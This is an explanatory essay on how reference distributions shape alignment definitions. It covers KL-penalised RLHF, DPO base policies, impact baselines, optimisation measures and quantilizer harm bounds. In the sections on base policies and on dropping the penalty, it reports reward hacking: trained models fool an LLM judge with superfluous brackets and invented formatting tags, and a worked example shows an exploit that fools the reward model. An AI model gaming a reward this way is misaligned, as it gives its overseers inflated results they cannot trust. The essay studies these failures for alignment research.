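# Choosing the reference distribution in quantitative definitions of AI alignment

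## What a reference distribution is and how to find it in a definition

A reference distribution is the probability distribution or measure against which a definition compares behaviour, outcomes or hypotheses. Such comparisons are common in AI alignment theory. Developers train language models with a penalty for diverging from an earlier version of the same model. To limit a robot's side effects, researchers compare the world after it acts with a world in which it did nothing. Theorists weight hypotheses by the length of the shortest program that expresses each one, and measure how strongly a system steers the world by how unlikely its results would be without it.

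All of these numbers depend on both the system and the reference. Definitions often leave the reference out, or a convention settles it and nobody mentions it again. Two people can then measure the same system and get different answers without either making a mistake.

### Distributions, policies and ratios

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. A measure is the same except that the numbers don't have to add up to 1, so plain counting is a measure. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability greater than zero.

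A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) uses the word this way for robots, where the situation is the state of the robot and its surroundings. A language model is also a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Two language models give two distributions over the same tokens.

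The density ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how many times as probable an outcome x is under P as under Q. Ratios multiply, which makes them awkward to add or average, so most definitions use their logarithm. Base-2 logarithms give bits, so a ratio of 8 is 3 bits because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Logarithms to base e (about 2.718) give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). Machine learning papers mostly use nats, often without specifying the unit.

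Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the most common comparison of two whole distributions in 1951. The KL divergence of P from Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over the support of P. To compute it, find the density ratio of each outcome, take the logarithm, and average the results with the weights that P gives. Some of the terms may be negative, but the total never is, and it equals zero only when P and Q are identical.

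The formula can also be interpreted in terms of data compression. An efficient code gives short strings to common symbols and long strings to rare ones, so each distribution has its own best code. If messages follow P but are encoded with the best code for Q, KL(P ‖ Q) is the average number of extra bits per symbol. Tom Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) calls it "the penalty for using the wrong machine".

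### One system and three references

A system P produces four outcomes, A, B, C and D, with probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The table compares P with an identical reference distribution, a uniform one, and one that makes A rare.

| Reference Q | Ratio P/Q for A | Ratio P/Q for B, C and D | KL(P ‖ Q) | KL(Q ‖ P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical: (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
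| Uniform: (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 bits | 0.62 bits |
| Lopsided: (0.01, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 70 | 0.30 | 3.77 bits | 1.64 bits |

For the uniform reference, the sum is 0.7 × log₂ 2.8 + 3 × 0.1 × log₂ 0.4, which is 1.04 − 0.40 = 0.64 bits. For the lopsided one, outcome A contributes 0.7 × log₂ 70 = 4.29 bits, and the other three subtract about half a bit. The system is the same in every row, but the result ranges from "no difference" to a difference that many people would call large.

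The divergence can exceed 3.77 bits. It grows by about 0.7 bits each time the probability that the reference gives A is halved, and it is infinite when that probability is zero. Formal results therefore tend to start with a condition on supports. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states its theorem on penalised training only for a reference whose support contains the support of every policy under consideration.

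The last two columns differ because KL(P ‖ Q) is an average over P and KL(Q ‖ P) is an average over Q. In an example from *Entropy and Diversity*, one language uses two symbols equally often, and another uses the first symbol with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Encoding the balanced language with the code made for the unbalanced one wastes at least 499 bits per symbol, while encoding the unbalanced language with the balanced one's code wastes less than one. The phrase "the KL divergence between the two policies" is therefore ambiguous unless the text also specifies which policy the average is taken over.

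KL divergence also violates the triangle inequality, so the divergence from p to r can be larger than the sum of the divergences from p to q and from q to r. In an example from the same book, with p = (0.9, 0.1), q = (0.2, 0.8) and r = (0.1, 0.9), that sum is 1.19 nats, while the divergence from p to r is 1.76 nats. A small divergence from a stand-in distribution therefore gives no simple bound on the divergence from the distribution it replaces.

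### How to find a hidden reference

A definition can depend on a reference distribution without naming it. Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, has the formula H(P) = Σ P(x) · log₂(1/P(x)), which mentions only P. The system above has an entropy of 1.36 bits, while four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits. The difference, 0.64 bits, is the system's KL divergence from the uniform reference. Entropy therefore implicitly compares a distribution with the uniform one, and is higher when the two are closer.

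Baez and Stay (2010), in *Algorithmic Thermodynamics*, make the same point and extend it to infinite lists of outcomes. No distribution gives every outcome on such a list the same probability, so the uniform distribution can't be the unstated default, and the author has to choose a reference distribution. Baez and Stay choose a distribution over computer programs that favours short ones. The length of the shortest program that prints a number is then, up to a constant, the information gained on learning that number, relative to the distribution of outputs from a randomly chosen program.

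In practice certain words and symbols give a reference away. Each of them calls for the question "relative to what?"

- A ratio. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) defines a quantity called concentrability as the largest value of π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s), over a class of policies and over all situations s and actions a. The reference sits in the denominator, and a reference that nearly excludes one action can make the whole quantity explode.
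- A divergence, a "distance", or talk of drift. These always need a second distribution. A bonus for entropy belongs here too: Rana and colleagues note that a KL penalty with a uniform reference turns into the "maximum entropy" objective, which rewards a policy for acting randomly.
- A difference from what is "normal", or the phrase "side effect". Somebody has decided what the normal course of events would be.
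- An average over goals or environments, which needs weights. Hibbard (2008) examined a formal measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which an agent's score depends on how the definition weights different environments. He showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the universal machine, the all-purpose computer behind those weights.
- A count of possibilities. "One in a million" assumes a particular million, and usually that its members are equally likely.
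- A description length. A description is short or long in some language.

The next step is to rewrite the definition so that the reference is an argument the user has to supply. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes counting the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, dividing by the number of all outcomes, and taking minus the base-2 logarithm. The 2023 post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* restates this with a default distribution D, the distribution of outcomes expected without the optimisation. The measure becomes −log₂ of the probability, under D, of doing at least that well. Achieving the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits if D is uniform. The same achievement scores 1 bit if D gives the best two outcomes a total probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if it gives them 1/1024. One commenter under the post objected that finding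 the default distribution "is the entire problem, basically". Rewriting the definition does not solve that problem, but it makes the choice of D explicit.

The same treatment works for the main families of definitions.

| Family | What gives the reference away | The definition with its reference written in | Relative to what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A divergence or a log ratio | reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) | The base policy π_ref |
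| Impact measure | A difference from "normal" | reward − λ · d(actual state, b) | The baseline b |
| Simplicity prior | A description length | weight of h = 2^(−length of the shortest program for h on U), scaled to sum to 1 | The universal machine U |
| Measure of optimisation | A count of possibilities | −log₂ D(outcomes at least as good) | The default distribution D |

The KL penalty comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce replies that score well on a learned imitation of human judgement. The reference is often the same model after supervised fine-tuning on example replies. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations often estimate the penalty token by token, as β times the difference between the log probabilities that the trained model and the reference assign to each token. β sets how much is subtracted from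 the reward for each nat of divergence from the reference, so its value means little unless the reference is known.

A single definition can contain more than one reference, so it is worth looking for others after finding the first. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) write the baseline as an explicit argument, which is good practice. But in several proposals, the function d, which measures deviation from that baseline, contains a second reference, the weights it gives to different goals. It compares how well the agent could pursue each goal from the actual state and from the baseline state, then adds up the weighted differences. One well-known version gives each of X goals the weight 1/X, which is a uniform distribution, without discussing the choice.

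A definition can also be relative to something other than a distribution. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can call a system an agent only relative to a frame: a boundary around the system, a choice of causal variables, a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones, and a view of which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. The principle about goals is needed because even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave open how to choose a frame. One can still ask what such a definition is relative to, but the calculations with ratios and bits do not apply to a frame.

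### Three jobs for a reference

After identifying the reference distribution, it helps to ask what purpose it serves. In some definitions it represents what people trust. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the base policy in RLHF as encoding "prior knowledge and safe behavior". Trust is even more explicit in the definition of quantilizers, agents that sample at random from the best fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports Jessica Taylor's result that sampling from the best tenth has at most ten times the expected cost of sampling from the trusted distribution itself. This bound is reassuring only if the trusted distribution's expected cost is small.

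In other definitions, the reference represents what would have happened otherwise. The baseline of an impact measure is usually a reference of this kind, and so is the default distribution in a measure of optimisation. Such a reference should be an accurate forecast, even if the outcomes it predicts are undesirable. A reference can also represent ignorance, as a prior over programs does. It should then give nonzero probability to a broad range of hypotheses, because no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero.

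These requirements can conflict. Lindner and colleagues describe the baseline as the result of a "default" or "safe" policy, and then show how much the two can differ. Doing nothing is both default and safe for a cleaning robot, but for a system driving a car on a highway it probably ends in a crash. An agent that crashes in the same way has then changed nothing relative to the baseline, so it receives no penalty. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had noticed this problem in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They suggested "following the road" as a better baseline, but thought it hard to define such a baseline independently of the task. Following the road is a trusted policy, but it does not describe what a car does when nobody steers.

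The conflict between ignorance and trust is less obvious and probably matters more. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a base policy that uses Bayesian reasoning to predict what a trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor has to leave some probability on actions the person would never take, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out. That uncertainty is correct in a prediction, but it creates a loophole when the prediction serves as a standard of safe conduct, because a reward-seeking agent can take those actions with only a modest KL penalty.

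The opposite mistake is also possible. If someone measured the optimisation in a self-driving system with a careful human driver as the default distribution, a system that drove just as well would score only about one bit, close to what luck would give it, however much skill the driving took. This is because the careful driver, though a reasonable reference for trust, doesn't describe what a car would do without a driver.

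A reference distribution's role can even change between a definition and its summary. Yudkowsky's post starts by counting outcomes, which expresses ignorance, and compares a good play with random reorderings of the letters in a book. A few paragraphs later, it refers to a prior measure for a world with no optimisation processes. A summary reposted in 2012 as *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* instead describes how improbable the result would be if "that process were not present". If that process is Shakespeare, the world without him still has Marlowe in it, so a good play is far less surprising there than one produced by shuffling letters.

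## Choosing the base policy for a KL penalty

A language model trained only to maximise a learned reward can end up producing replies that score highly and read badly. Developers usually counter this with a KL penalty for departing from a base policy, π_ref. For a given prompt, training then maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is a reply drawn from the trained policy π, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

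### The best policy under the penalty

This objective has an exact optimum. Define a new policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for the reward in J(π), the terms in π_ref cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

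The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so the optimum is π*. This is the base policy with each reply's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

The formula implies that the ratio between the probabilities of two replies under π* is their ratio under π_ref multiplied by exp(reward difference/β). Two replies with equal rewards therefore keep the ratio they had in the base policy, however small β is. For example, if a program gives every correct solution to a maths problem a reward of 1, the base policy determines how π* divides its probability among the correct solutions. A reply with probability zero under π_ref also has probability zero under π*, whatever its reward.

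Longer training can bring the policy closer to π*, but it does not change π*, which depends only on the base policy, the reward and β. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) discuss this in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, under the heading "The Prior Never Fades".

Suppose ordinary replies have reward 1, an exploit that fools the reward model has reward 3, and β is 1. If the base policy gives the exploit probability 0.01, the ordinary replies have a total weight of 0.99 × e¹ = 2.69 and the exploit has a weight of 0.01 × e³ = 0.20. The optimal policy then chooses the exploit with probability 0.20/2.89, or about 7%. If the base policy gives the exploit probability 0.0001 instead, that falls to about 0.07%. The table repeats the calculation for smaller values of β.

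| β | Exploit's odds multiplied by | Share in the optimum if base probability is 0.01 | If 0.0001 | If 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.07% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 36% | 0.54% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 99.6% | 69% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 490 million | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0% |

A low base probability protects against the exploit only while β is fairly large compared with the difference in reward. Training for reasoning often uses a much smaller β. Jia and colleagues calculate that with β at 0.001 and a reward difference of 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the exploit by about 2 × 10⁴³⁴. Whether the exploit started at 0.01 or 0.0001 then hardly affects the optimum, and the base policy matters mainly for replies with equal rewards and replies to which it gives zero probability. But actual training can stop far short of the optimum, because a model has to sample a reply before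 it can learn from its reward.

The optimum depends on β only through its ratio to the rewards, so doubling both leaves the optimum unchanged. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with ratios of reward difference to β of 5,000, 2,000 and 200. At lower ratios, the model learned more slowly and its accuracy levelled off later, at a lower value. Readers therefore need both β and the scale of the rewards to know how strong the penalty is.

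An excellent answer that the base policy almost never gives needs as large a reward advantage as an equally rare exploit to overcome the KL penalty. The penalty suppresses both more under a narrow base policy than under a broad one.

### The default and its alternatives

The base policy is usually the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Cha and Cho (2025) note in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, typically used the policy from the previous iteration instead. Work on language models from 2019 onwards switched to the initial SFT model, and this became standard practice for systems such as InstructGPT and Claude.

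The best reason to use the initial model as the reference is that the reward model's scores should be most accurate on replies like that model's. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the comparisons used to train a reward model usually come from pairs of replies sampled from the initial model. The penalty keeps the policy near those replies, though how much safety this provides is a separate question. If the comparisons came from some other model, that model would be a better reference. If a program checks the answers and there is no reward model, this reason largely disappears.

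The main options are as follows.

| Base policy | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | It covers a very wide range of text | Much of that text does not answer the prompt |
| SFT model | It already answers prompts, and the reward model often learned from its replies | Its gaps and bad habits carry over |
| Stronger model | The penalty pulls towards better replies | The two models may be too different |
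| Periodically reset copy of the policy | The policy can move far in small stages | The original anchor gradually loses its hold |
| Current behaviour policy | It matches the replies that training is sampling | It limits each step but not the total distance |
| Several models combined | Each can contribute something | Results depend on how one combines them |
| Uniform | It needs no second model and keeps replies varied | It gives nonsense as much weight as sense |
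| None | Nothing holds back improvement | Nothing holds back exploitation of a flawed reward |

Developers who want a small final model often start alignment from a distilled model, a compact one trained to imitate a larger one, and also use it as the reference. Cha and Cho argue that distillation tends to remove rare behaviours, which alignment can then hardly restore because the policy seldom samples them and the penalty on them is large. They first tested this with mixtures of bell curves, where the true distribution had eight peaks, a broad model had six, and a distilled model had three or four. Training towards one chosen peak gave higher rewards and varied less between runs when they trained the broad model and then distilled it than when they distilled first.

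Cha and Cho then repeated the comparison with small language models. One pipeline aligned a model with 360 million parameters and then distilled it to 135 million, while the other distilled first. Aligning first again gave a higher reward. The result supports a broad reference, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the pipelines also differed in starting policy and in model size during alignment. Separating these effects would require keeping the starting model fixed and changing only the reference.

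### DPO and stronger references

The clearest experiments of that kind use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of replies, where people or another model preferred one reply to the other. It relies on the rearranged formula above, which expresses a reply's reward in terms of the ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y).

DPO also assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability of preferring reply w to reply l is σ(r(w) − r(l)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The term β log Z is the same for both replies and cancels. Training then adjusts π so that σ(z) is high for the observed preferences, where

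z = β · [ log(π(w)/π(l)) − log(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)) ]

The second logarithm comes entirely from the reference. DPO therefore trains the model to favour the better reply more than the reference does, and this can happen even if the worse reply remains more likely. Suppose the reference makes the worse reply (l) 20 times as likely as the better one (w), the better reply's reward is higher by 2, and β is 1. The optimum divides that ratio by e² ≈ 7.4, so the worse reply is still 2.7 times as likely. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition: the optimum ranks a pair correctly only if log(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)) is greater than minus the reward difference divided by β.

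Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives whenever this condition fails. That seems too strong. They acknowledge that RLHF with the same penalty has the same badly ranked optimum. DPO also has that optimum if it has enough comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. A safer conclusion is that both methods can inherit a bad ranking from their reference.

They also point out that, in practice, DPO's learning signal fades too early. The signal from a pair is proportional to σ(−z), which equals 0.5 when the policy is identical to the reference. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference favours the worse reply by 30 nats. By the time the model gives both replies equal probability, z is 3 and σ(−z) is only about 0.05, although the model doesn't yet favour the better reply.

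Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much the choice of reference affects DPO. They trained two SFT models with about 7 billion parameters, mistral-7b and tulu-2-7b, on 64,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4. For each model, the reference was either the SFT model itself or one of two stronger models, mistral-v0.2 (a later Mistral model) or llama3 (70 billion parameters). They tried several values of β for each combination and scored the trained models on AlpacaEval2, which has GPT-4 compare a model's replies with GPT-4's own and corrects for the advantage of long replies.

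| Trained model | Score before DPO | Itself as reference | mistral-v0.2 as reference | llama3 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b | 7.57 | 16.25 (β = 0.01) | 20.25 (β = 1.0) | 15.37 (β = 0.01) |
| tulu-2-7b | 8.50 | 10.46 (β = 0.02) | 7.85 (β = 1.0) | 11.17 (β = 1.0) |

The best reference depended on the model being trained. Mistral-7b did better with mistral-v0.2 than with llama3, even though llama3 scored higher on its own (34.40 against 20.55). With mistral-v0.2 as its reference, tulu-2-7b ended below its starting score, and its output degenerated whenever β was 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to be similar enough to the model being trained. Mistral-7b and mistral-v0.2 share a base model, while tulu-2-7b comes from Llama 2, an earlier member of the llama3 family. Two trained models are too few to establish this explanation, and the study has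 no measure of similarity that would predict which pairs work.

The best β also rose from 0.01 or 0.02 to 1.0 when each model had its more suitable reference, which makes sense if the penalty was pulling the model towards better replies. The best mistral-7b score, 20.25, is close to its reference's 20.55, so much of the gain may have come from imitating the reference rather than from the preference data, though the experiment can't separate the two.

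Changing β can reverse a comparison between methods. Earlier projects had trained these models with β at 0.1, and at that setting DPO scored lower than ORPO, which uses no reference model. After tuning β, Liu and colleagues obtained 16.25 with DPO and 14.7 with ORPO. Any comparison of references should therefore tune β separately for each reference. These are 2024 results on small models with an AI judge, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

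### References that move during training

A developer can also periodically replace the reference with a copy of the current policy. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, each round multiplies the policy by exp(r/β) and renormalizes it, so after k rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(k · r/β). This is the optimum for the original reference with a penalty coefficient of β/k, so in theory, resetting the reference gradually weakens the penalty. In the earlier example, five rounds at β = 1 raise the exploit's probability from 0.0001 to 0.69, just as a single round at β = 0.2 does.

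Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and found that resetting the reference policy raised the win rate against reference summaries for three of the four models. A large "gold" reward model replaced human judges, both in labelling the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model and in judging the models' summaries. In the Pythia family, the win rate rose from 62.2% with a fixed reference to 78.1% with resets at 1 billion parameters, and from 68.5% to 76.4% at 2.8 billion. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it rose from 54.1% to 70.2% at 0.5 billion parameters but fell slightly from 82.5% to 82.0% at 1.5 billion. For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed value of β matched the resets.

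The formula describes the policy that training would eventually reach, but these differences probably arise before then. Ackermann and colleagues argue that long training between resets leads to flat regions, where small changes to the model's parameters barely change the reward. In their runs, the reward model was more accurate for policies in such regions, so each round after a reset began with more accurate rewards.

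The advantage of resets is less clear elsewhere. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets and a fixed reference performed nearly equally for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and at 3 billion the fixed reference did better, 52.8% to 49.2%. A penalty on the size of the gradient, with no KL term, beat both at every size. Resets also need many more training steps, and they changed DPO's win rates on the Reddit task by less than two percentage points in either direction. They are worth trying when training relies on a learned reward model, but a tuned fixed reference may work as well.

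Periodically resetting the reference policy changes its purpose. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues reward short chains of reasoning and reset the reference periodically. They worry that a policy that changes too fast will learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. The reference therefore limits how fast the policy changes and no longer represents trusted behaviour. They report no comparison with a fixed reference.

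In the extreme case, the reference is always the behaviour policy, the one that generated the current batch of replies. The KL penalty is then zero at the start of each update and only limits the size of the step. The closest direct comparison comes from a related use of the reference. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each possible next token by the log ratio between a trained scoring model and a reference. Replacing the SFT model with the behaviour policy as the reference raised average accuracy on five sets of maths problems from 15.2% to 16.7% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 3.8% to 4.8% for Llama3.2-1B.

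Gao and colleagues give a statistical explanation. When the replies come from a policy other than the reference, the calculation needs correction weights, which become erratic as the two policies diverge. With the behaviour policy as reference, every weight equals 1. The Llama result is fragile, however, since scores fell slightly on two of the five sets. The researchers also changed the reference inside a reward rather than a KL penalty, so their result doesn't show that the behaviour policy is the better anchor for the penalty.

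### Several references at once

With several references π₁, π₂ and so on, the obvious penalty is a weighted sum of the separate KL divergences, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on that add up to 1. Writing out the logarithms shows that this sum equals, apart from a constant, a single KL divergence from

π̂(y) ∝ π₁(y)^α₁ · π₂(y)^α₂ · …

This is a weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The exact optimum therefore has the usual form, with π̂ in place of π_ref. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses this single combined reference. It also bounds how far a policy trained on n comparisons falls short of the optimum in the penalised objective, and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

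According to *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025), an earlier method, Multi-Reference Preference Optimization (MRPO), approximates the exact problem with a lower bound, which leads to a weighted harmonic mean. A third possibility is an ordinary average of the probabilities, which amounts to picking one of the references at random for each reply.

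How a developer combines reference models can matter as much as which models they choose. Suppose one reference gives the exploit from the earlier example probability 0.01, another gives it 0.0001, and both have weight 1/2. With β at 1, the exploit's share of the optimum is 3.6% with the ordinary average, 0.74% with the geometric mean and 0.15% with the harmonic mean. The geometric and harmonic means rule out a reply if any reference gives it probability zero, whereas the ordinary average rules it out only if every reference does. The ordinary average therefore suits a developer who wants broad coverage, while the geometric mean suits one who wants each reference to be able to rule out a reply.

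So far, the practical results of combining references are discouraging. Wu and Echarghaoui trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO and seven references ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On one preference dataset, six of the seven references, each used alone, beat every method they tried for combining them. On a second dataset, only one method of combining them beat the single references, by a small margin, and several others failed numerically. They conclude that the choice of a single reference matters little and that the reference mainly keeps the text coherent.

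This result doesn't necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Wu and Echarghaoui checked how often the trained model gave the preferred reply of a pair the higher probability, after adjusting for length. They didn't judge the replies the model wrote. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Liu and colleagues lowered β from 0.01 to 0.005 for mistral-7b, the share of correctly ranked pairs rose from 60.5% to 70.4%, while the AlpacaEval2 score fell from 16.25 to 12.36. Wu and Echarghaoui's result therefore supports the claim that the reference hardly matters for how one very small model ranks pairs, but the claim remains untested for the quality of that model's replies.

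### A uniform reference, or none

The KL objective can also be written as

J(π) = E[r(y) + β log π_ref(y)] + β · H(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy. In this form the base policy acts as a second reward, which is higher for replies that it considers likely. With a uniform base policy, the second reward is the same for every reply, which leaves only the entropy bonus mentioned earlier.

Liu and colleagues prove that "reference-free" DPO is equivalent to DPO with a uniform reference. In their experiment, mistral-7b scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval2 when trained this way, compared with 16.25 for ordinary DPO, and its replies averaged 745 tokens instead of 359. Longer replies offer more room for variety, which may explain part of the difference in length. With a reference that ignores the prompt and depends only on how plausible a reply is as text, the model scored 13.63.

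An entropy bonus has shown little lasting benefit in training for reasoning either. Jia and colleagues tested two versions of the bonus on Qwen3-8B, applying each for the first 500 training steps and then removing it for another 500. Both versions made the policy more varied at first, but neither improved final accuracy over training without the bonus.

In reinforcement learning, dropping the KL penalty differs from dropping the reference in DPO because no entropy bonus replaces the penalty. Any policy that always earns the highest available reward is then optimal, regardless of the base policy. Developers of reasoning models have moved towards dropping the penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams did so in 2025 for tasks with rule-based rewards, whereas the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training.

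Whether this is wise seems to depend on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In some runs a program checked the answers, and in others a language model with access to the correct solution graded them. The table gives accuracy on test problems after training.

| Source of reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty, no KL |
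|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With a program as the checker, the KL penalty brought no benefit and hurt the smaller model. With a model as the judge, training without any penalty reduced the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Models trained this way learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. This fits the original reason for anchoring to the SFT model, which was to stay where a fallible reward is still accurate. The results in the last column suggest that the KL penalty may not be the only remedy, although they cover only small models from a single family.

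For larger models with a reliable checker, the penalty may hardly matter. When Jia and colleagues removed it from the training of Qwen3-8B on maths problems, the average score on five benchmarks went from 59.87% to 60.27%. The score rose on three benchmarks and fell on the other two. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the gain was 3.33 points, equivalent to one problem. They also changed how training divides the reward among correct replies. This affected the average far more than the penalty did, and the version with the penalty then came out slightly ahead, at 66.53% against 65.65%.

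Even these runs without a KL penalty used a kind of reference, the policy that had sampled the replies. The algorithm computed the ratio of each reply's probability under the new policy to its probability under the sampling policy, and it "clipped" this ratio, which removes the incentive to push it beyond a set range. Clipping discourages large changes within an update, but as Jia and colleagues point out, it does not firmly limit how far the policy moves.

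## What closeness to a trusted distribution guarantees

The experiments so far compared how well models perform after training with different references. A safety argument instead requires a limit on how much harm a system can do while it stays close to a trusted distribution. That limit depends on the measure of closeness and on whether the reference is the trusted distribution or only resembles it.

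### Quantilizers

A quantilizer ranks actions by a proxy reward, the reward optimised in place of what the designers want, and samples from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution D. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as under D, and every other action gets probability zero.

This puts a limit on harm. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative and which the designers may know nothing about. If P is the quantilizer's distribution, then

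Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

because P(a) is never more than D(a)/q. With q = 0.01, expected harm grows at most 100-fold. If sampling from D leads to disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most one time in ten thousand. If the base rate is one in a thousand, the limit is one in ten, and from one in a hundred upwards there is no guarantee at all. Rare disasters are also hard to count. It takes about three million samples without a disaster to be 95% confident that the base rate is below one in a million.

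Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the optimal policy chose the exploit from the previous section more than 99.99% of the time, even when the exploit's base probability was 0.0001. But a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it at most 0.1% of the time.

Every ratio S(a)/D(a) must be limited, rather than some average of them, because an adversary could choose which actions are harmful. Suppose the designers know only the average harm under D. For any strategy S, let a* be the action with the largest ratio, t. The adversary can place all the harm on a* by setting c(a*) = 1/D(a*), which makes expected harm 1 under D and t under S. The worst-case growth in harm therefore equals the largest ratio, so keeping that growth to at most 1/q requires keeping every ratio to at most 1/q. Under that rule, a strategy gets the most proxy reward by giving the best action the maximum probability, D(a)/q, then doing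 the same for the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. Taylor's paper, as MIRI summarised it, shows that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this limit on expected harm.

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest reward, has a similar limit. A reply a can be kept only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most n · D(a). Keeping the best of 100 replies therefore increases expected harm at most 100-fold.

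The same limit applies to success. If the trusted distribution solves a problem one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most one time in ten thousand. The post *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes an AI that can solve Sudoku, but not the way a person would. If it learns to imitate people filling in puzzles, its imitation will rarely produce a correct grid, and neither will a quantilizer that samples from that imitation.

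The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing adds little to a model that already imitates people, since whatever makes the model more powerful also makes it more dangerous. One commenter replied that the proper comparison is with systems that don't imitate anyone. That seems right, but it still leaves a quantilizer useful mainly for tasks that samples from the trusted distribution already accomplish fairly often.

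### Where the limit on harm breaks down

The inequality above counts harms without subtracting benefits, which matters when ordinary actions have large effects in both directions. Suppose half of the actions in D do 1,000 units of unseen good and the other half do 1,000 units of unseen harm. The average effect is zero, so D looks harmless. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 could choose only from the harmful half, at an average loss of 1,000. The inequality still holds, because the expected harm under D, counting only harms, was 500.

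Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. He split true performance into an explicit reward, which the agent is given, and an implicit reward, which it must infer from demonstrations. Quantilizers have the best guarantee when the implicit reward has an upper limit, so that the proxy may greatly overestimate an action but can't greatly underestimate one. If the implicit reward has only a lower limit, either plain optimisation or plain imitation has a better guarantee. With neither limit, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

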